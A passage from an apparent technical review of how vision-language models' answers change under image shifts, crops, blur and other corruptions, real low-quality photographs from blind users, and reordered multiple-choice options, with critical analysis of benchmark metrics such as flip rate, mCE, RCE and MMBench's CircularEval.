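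An obvious explanation is low confidence, since a model that can hardly decide between two answers will often be wrong and will also switch easily. The data mostly support this. The model's confidence had a correlation of 0.76 with visual stability and 0.28 with stability under rephrasing. The two kinds of stability had a correlation of 0.26 with each other, but these three figures imply a correlation of only about 0.08 when confidence is held constant.

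Rosenfeld and colleagues measured the link using mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another, and found that 27.6% of it remained after accounting for confidence. They take this as a sign of a direct connection. But they sorted confidence into only ten bins, and differences in confidence within a bin could explain some of the remaining link.

*Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that stability adds information beyond confidence. They tested 15 open models, including the Qwen3.5 family, on facts about species and landmarks, and measured how much the internal signals behind a correct answer changed when the photograph or the wording changed. They then picked stable and unstable cases with equal confidence and added random image perturbations one after another. The share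 of stable cases that survived every perturbation fell from 99.1% to 97.7%, while the share of unstable cases fell from 96.9% to 89.3%. However, unlike counting changed answers, their stability score requires access to the model's internals.

### Predicting another model's mistakes

An item that is difficult for one model may also be difficult for others. Rosenfeld and colleagues recorded which types of change affected the open models on each item, and trained a simple linear classifier on these records to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would answer correctly. They used three-quarters of the items for training and the rest for testing.

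Gemini answered 82% of all the items correctly. When the classifier was strict enough that 92% of the answers it accepted were correct, it accepted 40% of Gemini's correct answers. Accepting answers by Gemini's own confidence instead, with the same 92% correct, kept only 21%. At this setting, the classifier would accept about 36% of all answers and leave the rest for somebody to check.

This could be useful when a closed model does not provide confidence scores, but each new question has to go through several small models in dozens of versions, and the classifier needs a large set of questions on which somebody has already marked Gemini's answers. It would also be useful to compare this method with checking whether the small models give the same answer as Gemini, which takes one run of each. The stability patterns of different models overlap only modestly, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.35,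 the highest being between the two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL.

### Do the shifts resemble real camera movement?

In the sideways shifts, a strip that leaves the right edge of the picture reappears at the left edge. But a real camera that turns slightly loses a strip of the scene on one side and gains a new one on the other. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated this camera movement to test image classifiers, by cutting slightly different windows from a larger photograph.

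AFC, a network designed to be immune to wrap-around shifts, was not immune to realistic ones. For about 10% of images, a realistic shift of one pixel could alter the network's internal description of the image enough to change which other picture it matched best. The category it chose changed for fewer than 3%.

None of the VLMs is immune by design in this way, so it is unclear whether wrap-around makes their results look better or worse. Wrap-around probably isn't the main cause of the flips, because padding and cropping, which leave no misplaced strip, had almost the same flip rates. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate was 7% with padding and cropping and 6% with the shifts.

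Wani and colleagues point out that the same shift is also larger for some models than for others, because models resize images differently before processing them. LLaVA-1.5 reduces every image to 336 by 336 pixels, so a 16-pixel shift of an image 1,024 pixels wide becomes a shift of about five pixels. Shrinking an image to 90% has little effect if the model then resizes it, and LLaVA-1.5 changed only 2% of its answers after scaling, compared with 8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-1.5's low overall figure of 23% may therefore reflect an easier test.

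Rotating an image by 30 degrees changes it much more than shifting it by a few pixels, and can change the correct answer to a question such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?" Rosenfeld and colleagues had another language model separate the questions that depend on orientation from those that do not. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed more often, as they should, but many answers to the other questions changed too.

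### Unchecked rephrasings and repeat runs

The ten rephrasings affected 33% of the NaturalBench items on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen3-8B was prompted to keep each question's meaning, but the paper reports no human check that it did. Chou and colleagues checked the machine-written rephrasings in MM-R3 and found about 7% faulty. At that rate, if faults were independent, 52% of questions would have at least one faulty rephrasing among ten. A faulty rephrasing doesn't always change the answer, but the faults could explain a good part of the 33%.

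Some of the flips for GPT-4o and Gemini may be ordinary randomness, because a closed model's answers can vary even with random word choice turned off. The paper does not report a second run on the unaltered items, which would help measure this variation. The open models should not vary in this way.

### The same test on newer models

All the models in the 2025 study are now old. Wani and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL, Gemma-3 and LLaVA-OneVision with nearly the same image changes. For Qwen3-VL-2B on SeedBench, a single shift changed 6.2% of answers, and at least one shift changed the answer on 17% of items. These figures are nearly identical to those for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench. Counting all the types of image change, the answer changed on 37.6% of items.

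Those flips would barely show up in an accuracy score. Across 27,944 shifted inputs, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points, from 61.7% to 61.4%.

Wani and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust than smaller ones. Qwen3-VL-4B was more accurate than the 2B version, but the share of items affected rose to 47.6%, before falling back to 39.7% for the 8B version. However, these shares include the effect of the printed instructions, and they rise and fall with the flip rates for those instructions (19% for the 2B model, 27% for the 4B and 20% for the 8B), so the 4B model may just be more likely to follow printed instructions.

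The figures for Gemma-3 warrant more caution. The paper reports 47% accuracy for Gemma-3-4B on SeedBench, but its counts of changed and unchanged answers imply 23%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

Neither of these studies includes the leading closed models of 2026, so it is unknown how often a few pixels change their answers.

### Crops that keep the evidence and crops that remove it

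The label stays correct after cropping only if the part of the picture needed to answer the question is still there. Rosenfeld and colleagues state that their crops keep the necessary content in the vast majority of images. That is plausible for large photographs, since cutting 16 pixels off every side of a 1,024 by 768 image removes 7% of its area. The same crop removes 18% of a 400 by 300 image, which could include a person at the edge who should be counted in the answer.

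*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) sets out a rule for edited images. An edit that hides the evidence must make the question unanswerable, while an edit elsewhere must leave the original answer correct. For example, if the question is what number a runner is wearing, cropping out the trees behind her should not change the answer. If the crop removes the number, the right response is that the picture doesn't show it, but a flip rate would wrongly count this response as a failure.

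Between these two cases, part of the evidence is still visible. *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (2026) covers the object needed for the answer with a grey rectangle that grows in steps until it hides the object's whole bounding box. This kind of test can show whether a model's confidence falls as the evidence disappears. The original answer can't be counted as correct at every step, because at some point nobody could work it out from the picture.

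An earlier study, by Agarwal and colleagues in 2019, separated relevant from irrelevant content by erasing whole objects. Their software could erase 80 kinds of object. To spare the objects that a question or answer mentioned, it matched words such as "player" and "lady" to the category "person". It also did not erase large objects, because filling in the gap distorted the picture, or objects that overlapped much with the ones in the question.

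The weak point is the assumption that an object is irrelevant if the question does not mention it. An umbrella, for example, is evidence for the answer to "Is it raining?" Cropping avoids the artificial filling, but researchers still have to decide what counts as evidence.

### When a crop raises accuracy

Cropping a photograph much more heavily can help a model if the crop keeps the right part. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) used TextVQA questions for which they knew where in the photograph the answer was written. They cut out the smallest square containing the answer, enlarged it to the model's input size, and gave it to the model along with the full photograph. The table groups the questions by how much of the photograph the answer covers.

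| Accuracy without → with the crop | Under 0.5% of the image | 0.5% to 5% | 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.13% → 55.76% | 19.57% → 52.02% | 36.32% → 45.73% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.38% → 69.95% | 47.74% → 65.36% | 50.65% → 56.96% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.42% → 70.35% | 65.09% → 75.49% | 68.60% → 71.05% |
| GPT-4o | 65.76% → 75.63% | 72.81% → 81.32% | 69.17% → 71.72% |

Every model gained in every group, and each gained least when the text was already large. This fits the researchers' explanation that the models miss small details because resizing leaves too few pixels.

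But the crop also indicates where the answer is, so either effect could explain the gain. To separate the two, the researchers measured attention in the four open models. Most layers gave extra weight to the area containing the answer, even when the model answered wrongly. This suggests that finding the text was not the main difficulty, although attention to an area does not prove that the model had identified it as the right one.

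These figures are for the full photograph plus a crop. Sending only the crop removes the surroundings, and a user has to find the right area without knowing the answer. *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (2023) tested automatic cropping methods on BLIP-2. Cropping helped most with questions about written text and object attributes, but it made questions about counting or location harder because they need a view of the whole picture.

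A changed answer after a crop can therefore be a correction. If GPT-4o misreads a distant sign but reads it correctly in a close-up, the flip rate rises even though the model has done what a person would do. For crops of this size, counting how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right is more useful than the flip rate, and both counts should be broken down by question type.

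## Blur and other image damage: VLM-RobustBench

Researchers call blur, noise, heavy compression and similar damage to an image corruptions. Unlike a shift of a few pixels, corruptions make a picture visibly worse. Most tests of them follow ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark for image classifiers by Hendrycks and Dietterich. It adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ordinary test pictures, each at several levels of severity, and counts the classifier's errors.

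Some corruptions are hard for any system, so ImageNet-C compares these errors with those of an old reference network, AlexNet. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, restate the score like this:

corruption error = model's error rates, summed over the severity levels / reference model's error rates, summed over the same levels

Mean corruption error (mCE) is a model's corruption error averaged over all types of corruption. Suppose a model gets 10%, 20% and 30% of pictures wrong at three levels of blur, and the reference model gets 20%, 40% and 60% wrong. The model's corruption error for blur is the sum of its error rates divided by the sum of the reference model's, which is 60/120, or 50%.

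### A corruption benchmark for VQA

Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, adapted this method to questions about images. They took 3,000 photographs and 16,000 questions from VQA v2 and damaged each photograph in 14 ways at five levels of severity, which produced 210,000 new images. They did not use mCE, because it depends on the choice of reference model and counts every answer as either right or wrong, whereas VQA v2 gives partial credit.

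The replacement metric, the Visual Robustness Error, combines five measurements. The table lists them for ViLT, a small VQA system, under shot noise, which is graininess caused by the random arrival of light. ViLT's error was 28.7% on the clean images, 32.6% at the mildest noise level and 56.9% at the strongest.

| Measurement | How to calculate it | ViLT, shot noise |
|---|---|---|
| First drop | Rise in error at the mildest level / clean error | 0.136 |
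| Range of error | (Highest error − lowest error) / lowest error | 0.983 |
| Error rate | Slope of the best-fit line through the errors | 0.060 |
| Average error | Mean over the clean images and all five levels | 0.424 |
| Average difference | Mean rise above the clean error | 0.164 |

The researchers rescale each measurement so that the lowest value across all tested systems and corruptions becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. They then average the five rescaled values, with equal weights unless the user chooses others. A lower average is better.

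ViLT was the most robust of the six systems on the combined score, with 0.230, and LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 0.290. Yet LLaVA-1.5-13B was more accurate than ViLT under all 14 corruptions. ViLT does better on the combined score because two of the score's parts divide by the error on clean images or the lowest error, so the same rise in error counts for more in a system that was accurate to begin with. If both systems' errors rise by five points at the mildest level, the first drop is 0.17 for ViLT and 0.25 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose clean error is 20.2%. When Ishmam and colleagues gave average error a weight of 60%, LLaVA-1.5-13B moved to first place.

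The rescaling also makes each score depend on the other systems in the comparison, and one of them, PNP, has odd figures. PNP combines ready-made models without training them on VQA. Its error was 35.2% on clean images and at least 57% at the mildest level of every corruption, but it hardly rose at stronger levels. Under JPEG compression, for example, it went from 57.2% at the mildest level to 59.0% at the strongest. Mild compression alone is unlikely to add 22 points of error. The clean figure may have come from a different set-up, in which case PNP's reported loss of 31% of its accuracy is mostly an artefact of that difference.

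Averaged over the six systems, shot noise and zoom blur (the streaks from moving a camera quickly towards an object) reduced accuracy the most, each by more than a fifth of the accuracy on clean images. Brightness changes reduced it the least, by 6.6%.

Some changes also alter the right answer. The supplement to *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* points out that a system that still answers "blue" after an image has turned grey is marked correct, even though the colour is no longer visible. The researchers had not relabelled the questions, so they left greyscale out of the results. They did include changes in colour saturation, which may cause a milder form of the same problem. Saturation changes left accuracy on "Is this" questions at 83.3%, among the highest for any corruption, but accuracy on "What color is" questions fell to 59.7%, the second lowest.

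### 133 settings and five scores

VLM-RobustBench tests newer models on a wider range of image damage. It uses 49 perturbations, including blur, noise, weather, compression, distortion, covered areas and colour changes. It applies 42 of them at low, mid and high severity, while the other seven, such as mirroring the image, are either on or off, which makes 133 settings in all. The 11 open models have between 4 and 30 billion parameters and come from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main results cover nine of these models, which had to reply with only the letter of an option.

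The questions come from two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMBench covers a broad range of perception and reasoning, and MMMU-Pro has university-level problems, here with ten options each. To make testing 133 settings practical, Saxena and colleagues used a fifth of each benchmark, which came to 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro.

Besides mCE, they report these figures:

- Accuracy drop is accuracy on the unaltered images minus accuracy on the altered ones.
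- Worst-case drop is a model's largest accuracy drop in any of the 133 settings.
- Visual gain, as before, is accuracy on the unaltered images minus the no-image baseline.
- Relative corruption error (RCE) is the accuracy drop divided by the visual gain, as a percentage.

RCE expresses how much of the benefit of having an image the damage has removed. At 100%, the model does no better than it would without an image. The figures for Qwen3-VL-8B show how much the division can matter:

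| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 90.2% | 35.2% |
| No-image baseline | 42.0% | 23.8% |
| Visual gain | 48.2 points | 11.4 points |
| Worst-case drop | 30.2 points | 9.0 points |
| RCE in that setting | 63% | 79% |

The loss on MMMU-Pro is less than a third as large in points, but it is a larger share of what the images had contributed to the score.

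### Which kinds of damage matter

Most mild damage did little harm. At low severity, 304 of the 378 combinations of model and corruption cost one point or less on MMBench. Even JPEG compression at high severity cost the Qwen3-VL models only 0.3 points on average. A few corruptions account for most of the large drops, as these averages for two of the families show:

| Accuracy drop on MMBench (points), low → mid → high | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
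|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 → 13.1 → 28.7 | 3.8 → 17.6 → 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 → 6.0 → 25.3 | 0.8 → 7.9 → 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 → 4.7 → 10.9 | 1.6 → 7.2 → 13.4 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 → 2.2 → 5.1 | 3.3 → 6.0 → 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 → 5.6 → 4.1 | 9.8 → 8.3 → 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 → 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.2 → 0.3 → 0.6 |

The largest drop for any model was 33.9 points, for Molmo2-8B with strong upsampling. Elastic distortion, which warps the picture unevenly, cost up to 28.8 points. Glass blur, which imitates the view through frosted glass, cost 8.1 points at low severity, averaged over the nine models. Darkening the picture to a tenth of its brightness cost only 1.6. (That last figure may be too low, since another table in the paper gives 4.0 points for the Qwen3-VL models, but even 4.0 is well below 8.1.)

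Saxena and colleagues conclude that visual severity is a poor guide to how much a model's performance will drop. This is convincing for comparisons between different corruptions. Within a single corruption, the oddest case is glass blur, where the drop shrinks as the severity rises. The way the levels are defined could explain this. Glass blur usually moves nearby pixels around as well as blurring them, but the paper lists only the amount of blur as changing between levels. If the pixels move equally far at all three levels, extra blur may smooth over the disorder and make the picture easier to read.

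The upsampling result is also hard to interpret because the paper does not specify whether the program crops the picture to its original frame size after enlarging it sixfold. If it does, only 1/36 of the picture is left, and anyone would do badly. If it keeps the whole picture, the enlargement removes nothing, and the loss of about 30 points reflects a serious fault in how the models process large images.

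### The patch hypothesis

Saxena and colleagues describe the models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile" and suggest a cause. Most VLMs cut an image into small square patches and turn each one into a vector. Elastic distortion and glass blur rearrange the detail inside a patch, so it may no longer resemble the patches the encoder learned from. Darkening or compressing a picture leaves edges and shapes roughly where they were.

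This hypothesis is untested. A test might compare encoders with different patch sizes, or compare moving pixels within patches with moving them across patch borders, but the study does neither. Its results fit the hypothesis only partly. Rotation, shear and perspective changes also move the image's contents relative to the patches, yet none of them is among the five most harmful high-severity corruptions on MMBench for any of the nine models. Strong shot noise, which moves nothing, lowered Gemma 3's score by 12.9 points.

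A simpler explanation for some of the losses is that the damage removed details needed to answer the questions. Unlike *NaturalBench*, the study has no human scores on its images, so its results don't show which ones a person could still read.

The differences between model families are more reliable. Strong shot noise reduced the accuracy of Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 by more than twice as much as that of Qwen3-VL or Molmo2. Size mattered less than family. The smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models both lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 3.8% of the settings, while InternVL3.5-4B did so in 9.8%.

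### How much of this could be chance

With a few hundred questions, a drop of one point may only reflect which questions the researchers happened to sample. Both accuracies come from the same questions, so the uncertainty depends on how many results changed. If a is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, b is the share that went from wrong to right, and n is the number of questions, the usual 95% margin is

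margin = 1.96 × √[(a + b − (a − b)²) / n]

On MMBench, low-severity corruptions changed an average of 1.79% of answers from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right. With 869 questions, the margin of error on the change in accuracy is about 1.1 points. The study labels a setting "benign" if accuracy drops by one point or less, so the label includes some settings where the true drop is two points.

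The large drops exceed the margin of error. For example, mild glass blur turned 10.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's results from right to wrong and lowered its accuracy by 8.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points.

Results on MMMU-Pro are less precise, and the real sample may be smaller than the 532 questions the paper states. Qwen3-VL-4B's published accuracy was 31.5%, but 167 right answers out of 532 would be 31.4% and 168 would be 31.6%. All nine published accuracies fit a sample of 324 questions. With that sample, the margin for a typical low-severity corruption is about 2.1 points, and each question accounts for 0.3 points.

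To support the claim that severity and difficulty are unrelated, Saxena and colleagues count a violation whenever a milder level of corruption lowers accuracy more than a stronger one, by any amount. They find violations in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro, and argue that these cannot be sampling noise because every run gives the same output. But repeating a run on the same questions does not show what would happen with other questions. On a benchmark where most corruptions have little effect, a difference of one question will often put two levels in the wrong order.

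### Flips and inverted colours

Turning the picture upside down lowered MMBench scores by an average of 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9. Saxena and colleagues call these changes trivial and the first two results catastrophic, but the changes sometimes alter the correct answer. A red bus turns cyan when its colours are inverted, and a cup to the left of a plate moves to the right when the picture is mirrored. Saxena and colleagues keep the original answers, so in these cases a model that describes the new picture correctly is marked wrong.

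Flips also make writing hard to read, which is a real difficulty for a model but one that most photographs don't present. Other perturbations raise similar doubts because they can change the correct answer. Shifting every hue by 90 degrees changes the correct answers to colour questions. Image style was the MMBench category with the largest average drop, and heavy processing can change a picture's style.

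Nobody has relabelled these items, so it is unclear how many of the ten points are real failures. The drops on MMMU-Pro were smaller, at 4.2 points for the upside-down picture and 1.4 for inverted colours. The changes to the images may have altered fewer correct answers there, or the models may have been using the images less.

### Dividing by visual gain

RCE is meant to separate the effect of image damage from the points a model can earn from the question alone. This works well when the visual gain is large. On MMBench the gain averages 46.7 points, so a few more right or wrong answers hardly change it.

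On MMMU-Pro, accuracy is 11.9 points higher with the images than without them on average, but only 7.1 points higher for Qwen3-VL-4B. If the sample has 324 questions, 7.1 points is 23 more right answers. Three more lucky guesses in the no-image run would reduce that difference to 20 and raise every RCE for this model by 15%.

The paper calls two settings "truly adversarial" because their RCE is above 100%, meaning that the model scored lower with the damaged image than with no image. Both are for this model on MMMU-Pro, where the accuracy drop was 7.4 points and the visual gain was 7.1, a difference of one question. The same model's average RCE on MMMU-Pro is −6.8%, which means that its accuracy was about half a point higher on average with damaged images. All 133 comparisons use the same run on unaltered images, so a slightly low score in that run is enough to produce this gain.

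A model's RCE also depends on how it behaves without an image. Suppose a model scores 80% with images and 40% without them, and blur lowers its score with images by eight points. Its RCE is 20%. If, without images, it declined to answer half of the questions it now guesses correctly, its no-image baseline would be 20% and its RCE would be 13%, although it would be no better at reading blurred images.

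mCE avoids this problem but mostly measures ordinary accuracy. On MMBench the reference model is Gemma 3, the least accurate of the nine. Qwen3-VL-30B has an mCE of 62.9%, but it already makes 63% as many errors as Gemma 3 on unaltered images (9.3% against 14.7%). For most of the other models, the two ratios are almost as close. Accuracy drops, reported alongside accuracy on unaltered images, show more about how damage affects a model.

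### Reasoning models and clear but distracting pictures

Saxena and colleagues also tested two versions of Qwen3-VL that write out their reasoning before they answer. On MMMU-Pro, the reasoning version of the 8B model scored 50.0% on unaltered images, and the ordinary version scored 35.2%. Strong upsampling lowered these scores to about 27% and about 26%, removing nearly all of the reasoning version's advantage.

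Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, compared six reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The two kinds responded similarly to 20 image corruptions on eight benchmarks. When both models in a pair had answered a question correctly before the image was corrupted, they were either both right or both wrong afterwards 91.1% of the time.

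The researchers then built Distract-Bench, which keeps the pictures clear but adds accurate, irrelevant details. A geometry diagram might gain a correct measurement that the problem does not need. An image-editing model made the changes, and people checked every picture and kept 506 in which the original answer still held.

| Accuracy | Original picture | With distraction | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
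| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| Its five reasoning versions | 71.9–83.4% | 61.3–75.3% | 8.1–12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Its reasoning version | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

All six reasoning models lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts. This is weaker evidence than six independent comparisons, because five of the six here use the same Qwen2.5-VL results. If that model scored too high on the altered pictures by chance, all five gaps are too large. The Qwen3-VL comparison is independent, but its gap of 2.8 points amounts to only 14 questions.

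Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' written answers. GPT-5 mentioned the added content in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its right ones, which fits their account that the models mistake it for evidence. But GPT-5 got 18.4% of the questions wrong before anything was added and 21.9% afterwards, so many of the wrong answers that mention the added content were probably wrong without it too. A better test would count mentions only among answers that went from right to wrong.

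### Photographs taken by blind people

A reasonable objection to all these benchmarks is that users do not send synthetically damaged images, such as photos enlarged sixfold. Real pictures also often have several faults at once, whereas VLM-RobustBench applies one perturbation at a time. A model could fail on elastic distortion and still handle every picture its users take.

One way to check this is with VizWiz, a collection of phone photographs and spoken questions from blind and visually impaired people. *V-ITI* (2025) notes that VizWiz pictures are often of lower quality than those in other VQA datasets, and that the questions are more conversational.

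*Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that 27% of the 20,523 training questions and 32% of the 4,319 validation questions are unanswerable. A model would get nearly a third of the validation set wrong if it never declined to answer, and would get that same third right if it always answered "unanswerable". A single accuracy figure therefore combines how well a model reads poor pictures with how well it recognises when they can't be read.

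The instruction to the model matters too. *HalluPrism* (2026) told models to return "unanswerable" when the picture was too unclear. Without such an instruction, a model may guess because it treats an answer as required. VLM-RobustBench's letter-only prompt doesn't allow this reply on a damaged MMBench picture, even when it would be the right one.

Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, used VizWiz photographs to measure how picture quality affects four VLMs. The models wrote captions instead of answering questions, but the task is close to identifying the product somebody is holding, a common VizWiz question. The researchers chose 1,859 photographs of packaged products that people could identify. Of these, 729 were of good quality, and the other 1,130 had a flaw, such as blur, bad framing or rotation, marked by at least four of five crowd workers. A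 caption counted as correct only if it got details such as the brand and variety right, so "Coke Zero" was wrong for a Diet Coke. Researchers graded all 7,436 captions by hand without knowing which model had written them.

| Products identified correctly | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
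| Any flaw | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

Real flaws were therefore associated with large losses in accuracy even in two leading models of 2025, and with much larger losses in the open models. Newer models may do better, but these results are enough to show that real damage causes trouble as well as artificial damage. Tests that apply one fault at a time also miss much of the problem, because nearly 60% of the flawed photographs had more than one flaw, and GPT-4.1's accuracy was 82.8% with a single flaw and 69.4% with several.

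But the two groups contain different photographs, so picture quality may not explain all of GPT-4.1's 24-point gap. For example, a badly framed photograph may cut off the flavour on the label, but a researcher who sees the rest of the package can look the product up online. Synthetic tests avoid this problem by comparing each picture with a damaged copy of itself.

The selection of photographs has the opposite effect. Garg and colleagues had to leave out pictures that people could not identify, because they could not have marked the captions, but users send such pictures too. An earlier study that they cite examined 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages and found that only 46% were legible. For the rest, the safe response is to ask for another photograph, which would not count as a correct caption.

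Natural photographs can also show which synthetic settings are realistic. The strongest rotation in VLM-RobustBench is 30 degrees, and it is not among the most harmful corruptions on MMBench for any model. Garg and colleagues counted a product as rotated only if it was more than 45 degrees from upright, and over a third of their flawed photographs met that threshold. Molmo identified 34.5% of the products when rotation was the only flaw, compared with 86.8% when there was no flaw. The 34.5% figure comes from only 55 photographs, and VLM-RobustBench tests a newer generation of Molmo. Still, a rotation test that stops at 30 degrees leaves out angles that are common in these users' photographs.

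## Reordered answer options: the MMBench rule

MMBench, the multiple-choice benchmark that Saxena and colleagues used for their damaged images, includes a consistency test in its ordinary scoring, whereas researchers usually have to run a robustness test separately from the benchmark it is based on. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *MMBench*, call this test CircularEval. A model answers each question as many times as it has options, with the options moved round one place each time, and gets the point only if it is right every time. CircularEval is the strictest form of the consensus score, applied to option order instead of question wording.

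The revised version of MMBench has 3,217 questions, each with two to four options.

### One question in four orders

To illustrate the rule, Liu and colleagues use a picture of four apples and the question "How many apples are there in the image?"

| Pass | A | B | C | D | Right letter | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A | A |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | D | D |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | C | B |
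| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | B | B |

The model is right in three passes out of four but scores zero for the question. Testing can stop after the third pass, since the fourth can't change the result.

Random guessing gets a four-option question right 25% of the time in a single pass, but only (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%, of the time in all four passes. A model that always picks "A" is right in exactly one of the four passes, so it gets no credit for the question. With only two options, and therefore two passes, random guessing still succeeds 25% of the time.

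These figures assume that the model guesses afresh in each pass. A model that picks "3" because three is a common answer will pick it wherever it appears among the options, and will get the point whenever three is right. The rule therefore does not correct for language priors. It would also miss Qwen3.5's tendency, found by Wu and Latecki, to conclude that two things are different. *VGenST-Bench* (2026), a video benchmark that uses the same rule, overstates its effect in claiming that the rule ensures accuracy "reflects genuine reasoning".

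GPT-4 scored only 2.9% on MMBench's test questions without the images. The rule isn't the only reason for that low score, because Liu and colleagues had used GPT-4 and other language models to find and remove questions that could be answered from the text alone.

### What the rule did to early scores

Liu and colleagues compared the two ways of scoring on MMBench's development questions. The models are now of historical interest only.

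| Model | One pass | Every pass right | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7% | 2.6% | 34.1 |
| VisualGLM-6B | 63.1% | 36.1% | 27.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.7% | 62.5% | 11.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.8% | 67.2% | 8.6 |
| GPT-4V | 85.1% | 74.3% | 10.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 85.1% | 76.4% | 8.7 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8% | 79.1% | 4.7 |

InternLM-XComposer2 scored slightly below GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Max on a single pass but above both under the rule. GPT-4V sometimes refused to answer, mostly when asked to identify celebrities, and one refusal is enough to lose a question. Refusals explain little of its deficit, though, since counting them all as correct would have raised its test score by only 1.9 points.

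Liu and colleagues also value the rule because it shows larger gaps between models. The 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 led the 7B version by 2.1 points on a single pass and by 4.7 under the rule. Some widening is automatic whenever a model has to be right several times. If option order had no effect on either model and their errors fell at random over four passes, the gap would still grow to about 3.5 points.

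### Order effects and ordinary randomness

*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule to three sizes of GPT-5 on three other benchmarks.

| One order → every rotation right | SITE | MMSI | CoreCognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 71.0% → 48.0% | 31.3% → 9.8% | 72.3% → 66.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9% → 58.3% | 33.1% → 13.8% | 80.2% → 71.4% |
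| GPT-5 | 80.1% → 72.4% | 41.9% → 26.1% | 86.6% → 83.4% |

GPT-5 averaged 41.4% accuracy over all rotations of MMSI's answer options, almost the same as in the original order. As with rewording and small shifts, the average does not show how often individual results changed.

Some of these losses may be due to ordinary randomness rather than the order of the options. *FRAMEEVIDENCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) checked for this with 288 Chinese questions about where objects are relative to each other. GPT-5.6 answered 45.5% correctly in the original order and 18.8% correctly in all four rotations. When the researchers repeated the test without moving the options, its accuracy was 45.1%, but 46.5% of its answers changed.

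GPT-5.6 answered 28.5% of the questions correctly both times when the order stayed the same, and between 28.1% and 31.3% when the second run used a rotated order. Rotating the options therefore did no measurable harm beyond that of asking again. The test used low reasoning effort and hard questions, so GPT-5.6 may be more consistent in other settings. But a drop under the MMBench rule is evidence of sensitivity to order only if it is compared with an unchanged repeat run, like the one Chou and colleagues used for rewordings. Liu and colleagues compared one pass with all passes and had no such control.

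InternVL3-8B fell from 30.2% to 7.6% in the same study. It ran with random word choice turned off, so the order of the options probably caused the drop. It chose the same answer in all four rotations, right or wrong, on only 23.6% of the questions.

When reordering the options does change an answer, the model may prefer a certain position, or it may be so unsure that any small change would alter its answer. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a paper on text-only models, separates these two causes by multiplying the share of questions whose answer changes between orders by a measure of how unevenly those answers favour certain letters. Across 41 models, the first factor varied with accuracy and uncertainty, and the second varied with the model's built-in preference for particular letters. The MMBench score doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

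Position preferences vary a lot between families of VLMs. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) measures them with a simple ratio:

R = accuracy with the right answer in its worst position / accuracy with it in its best position

A model with no preference has an R of 1. The LLaVA models had values between 0.33 and 0.67 and always did best when the right answer came first. The Qwen models' values never fell below 0.85.

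*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) shuffled the answer options of an image task and found that GPT-6 Luna, a newer closed model, also has a strong position preference. Yet the model's accuracy was only 1.1 to 1.5 points higher in the original order than in the shuffled ones. The paper suggests that the original order may have appeared in the model's training data or may happen to match its position preference.

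### Reordering and rewording in one study

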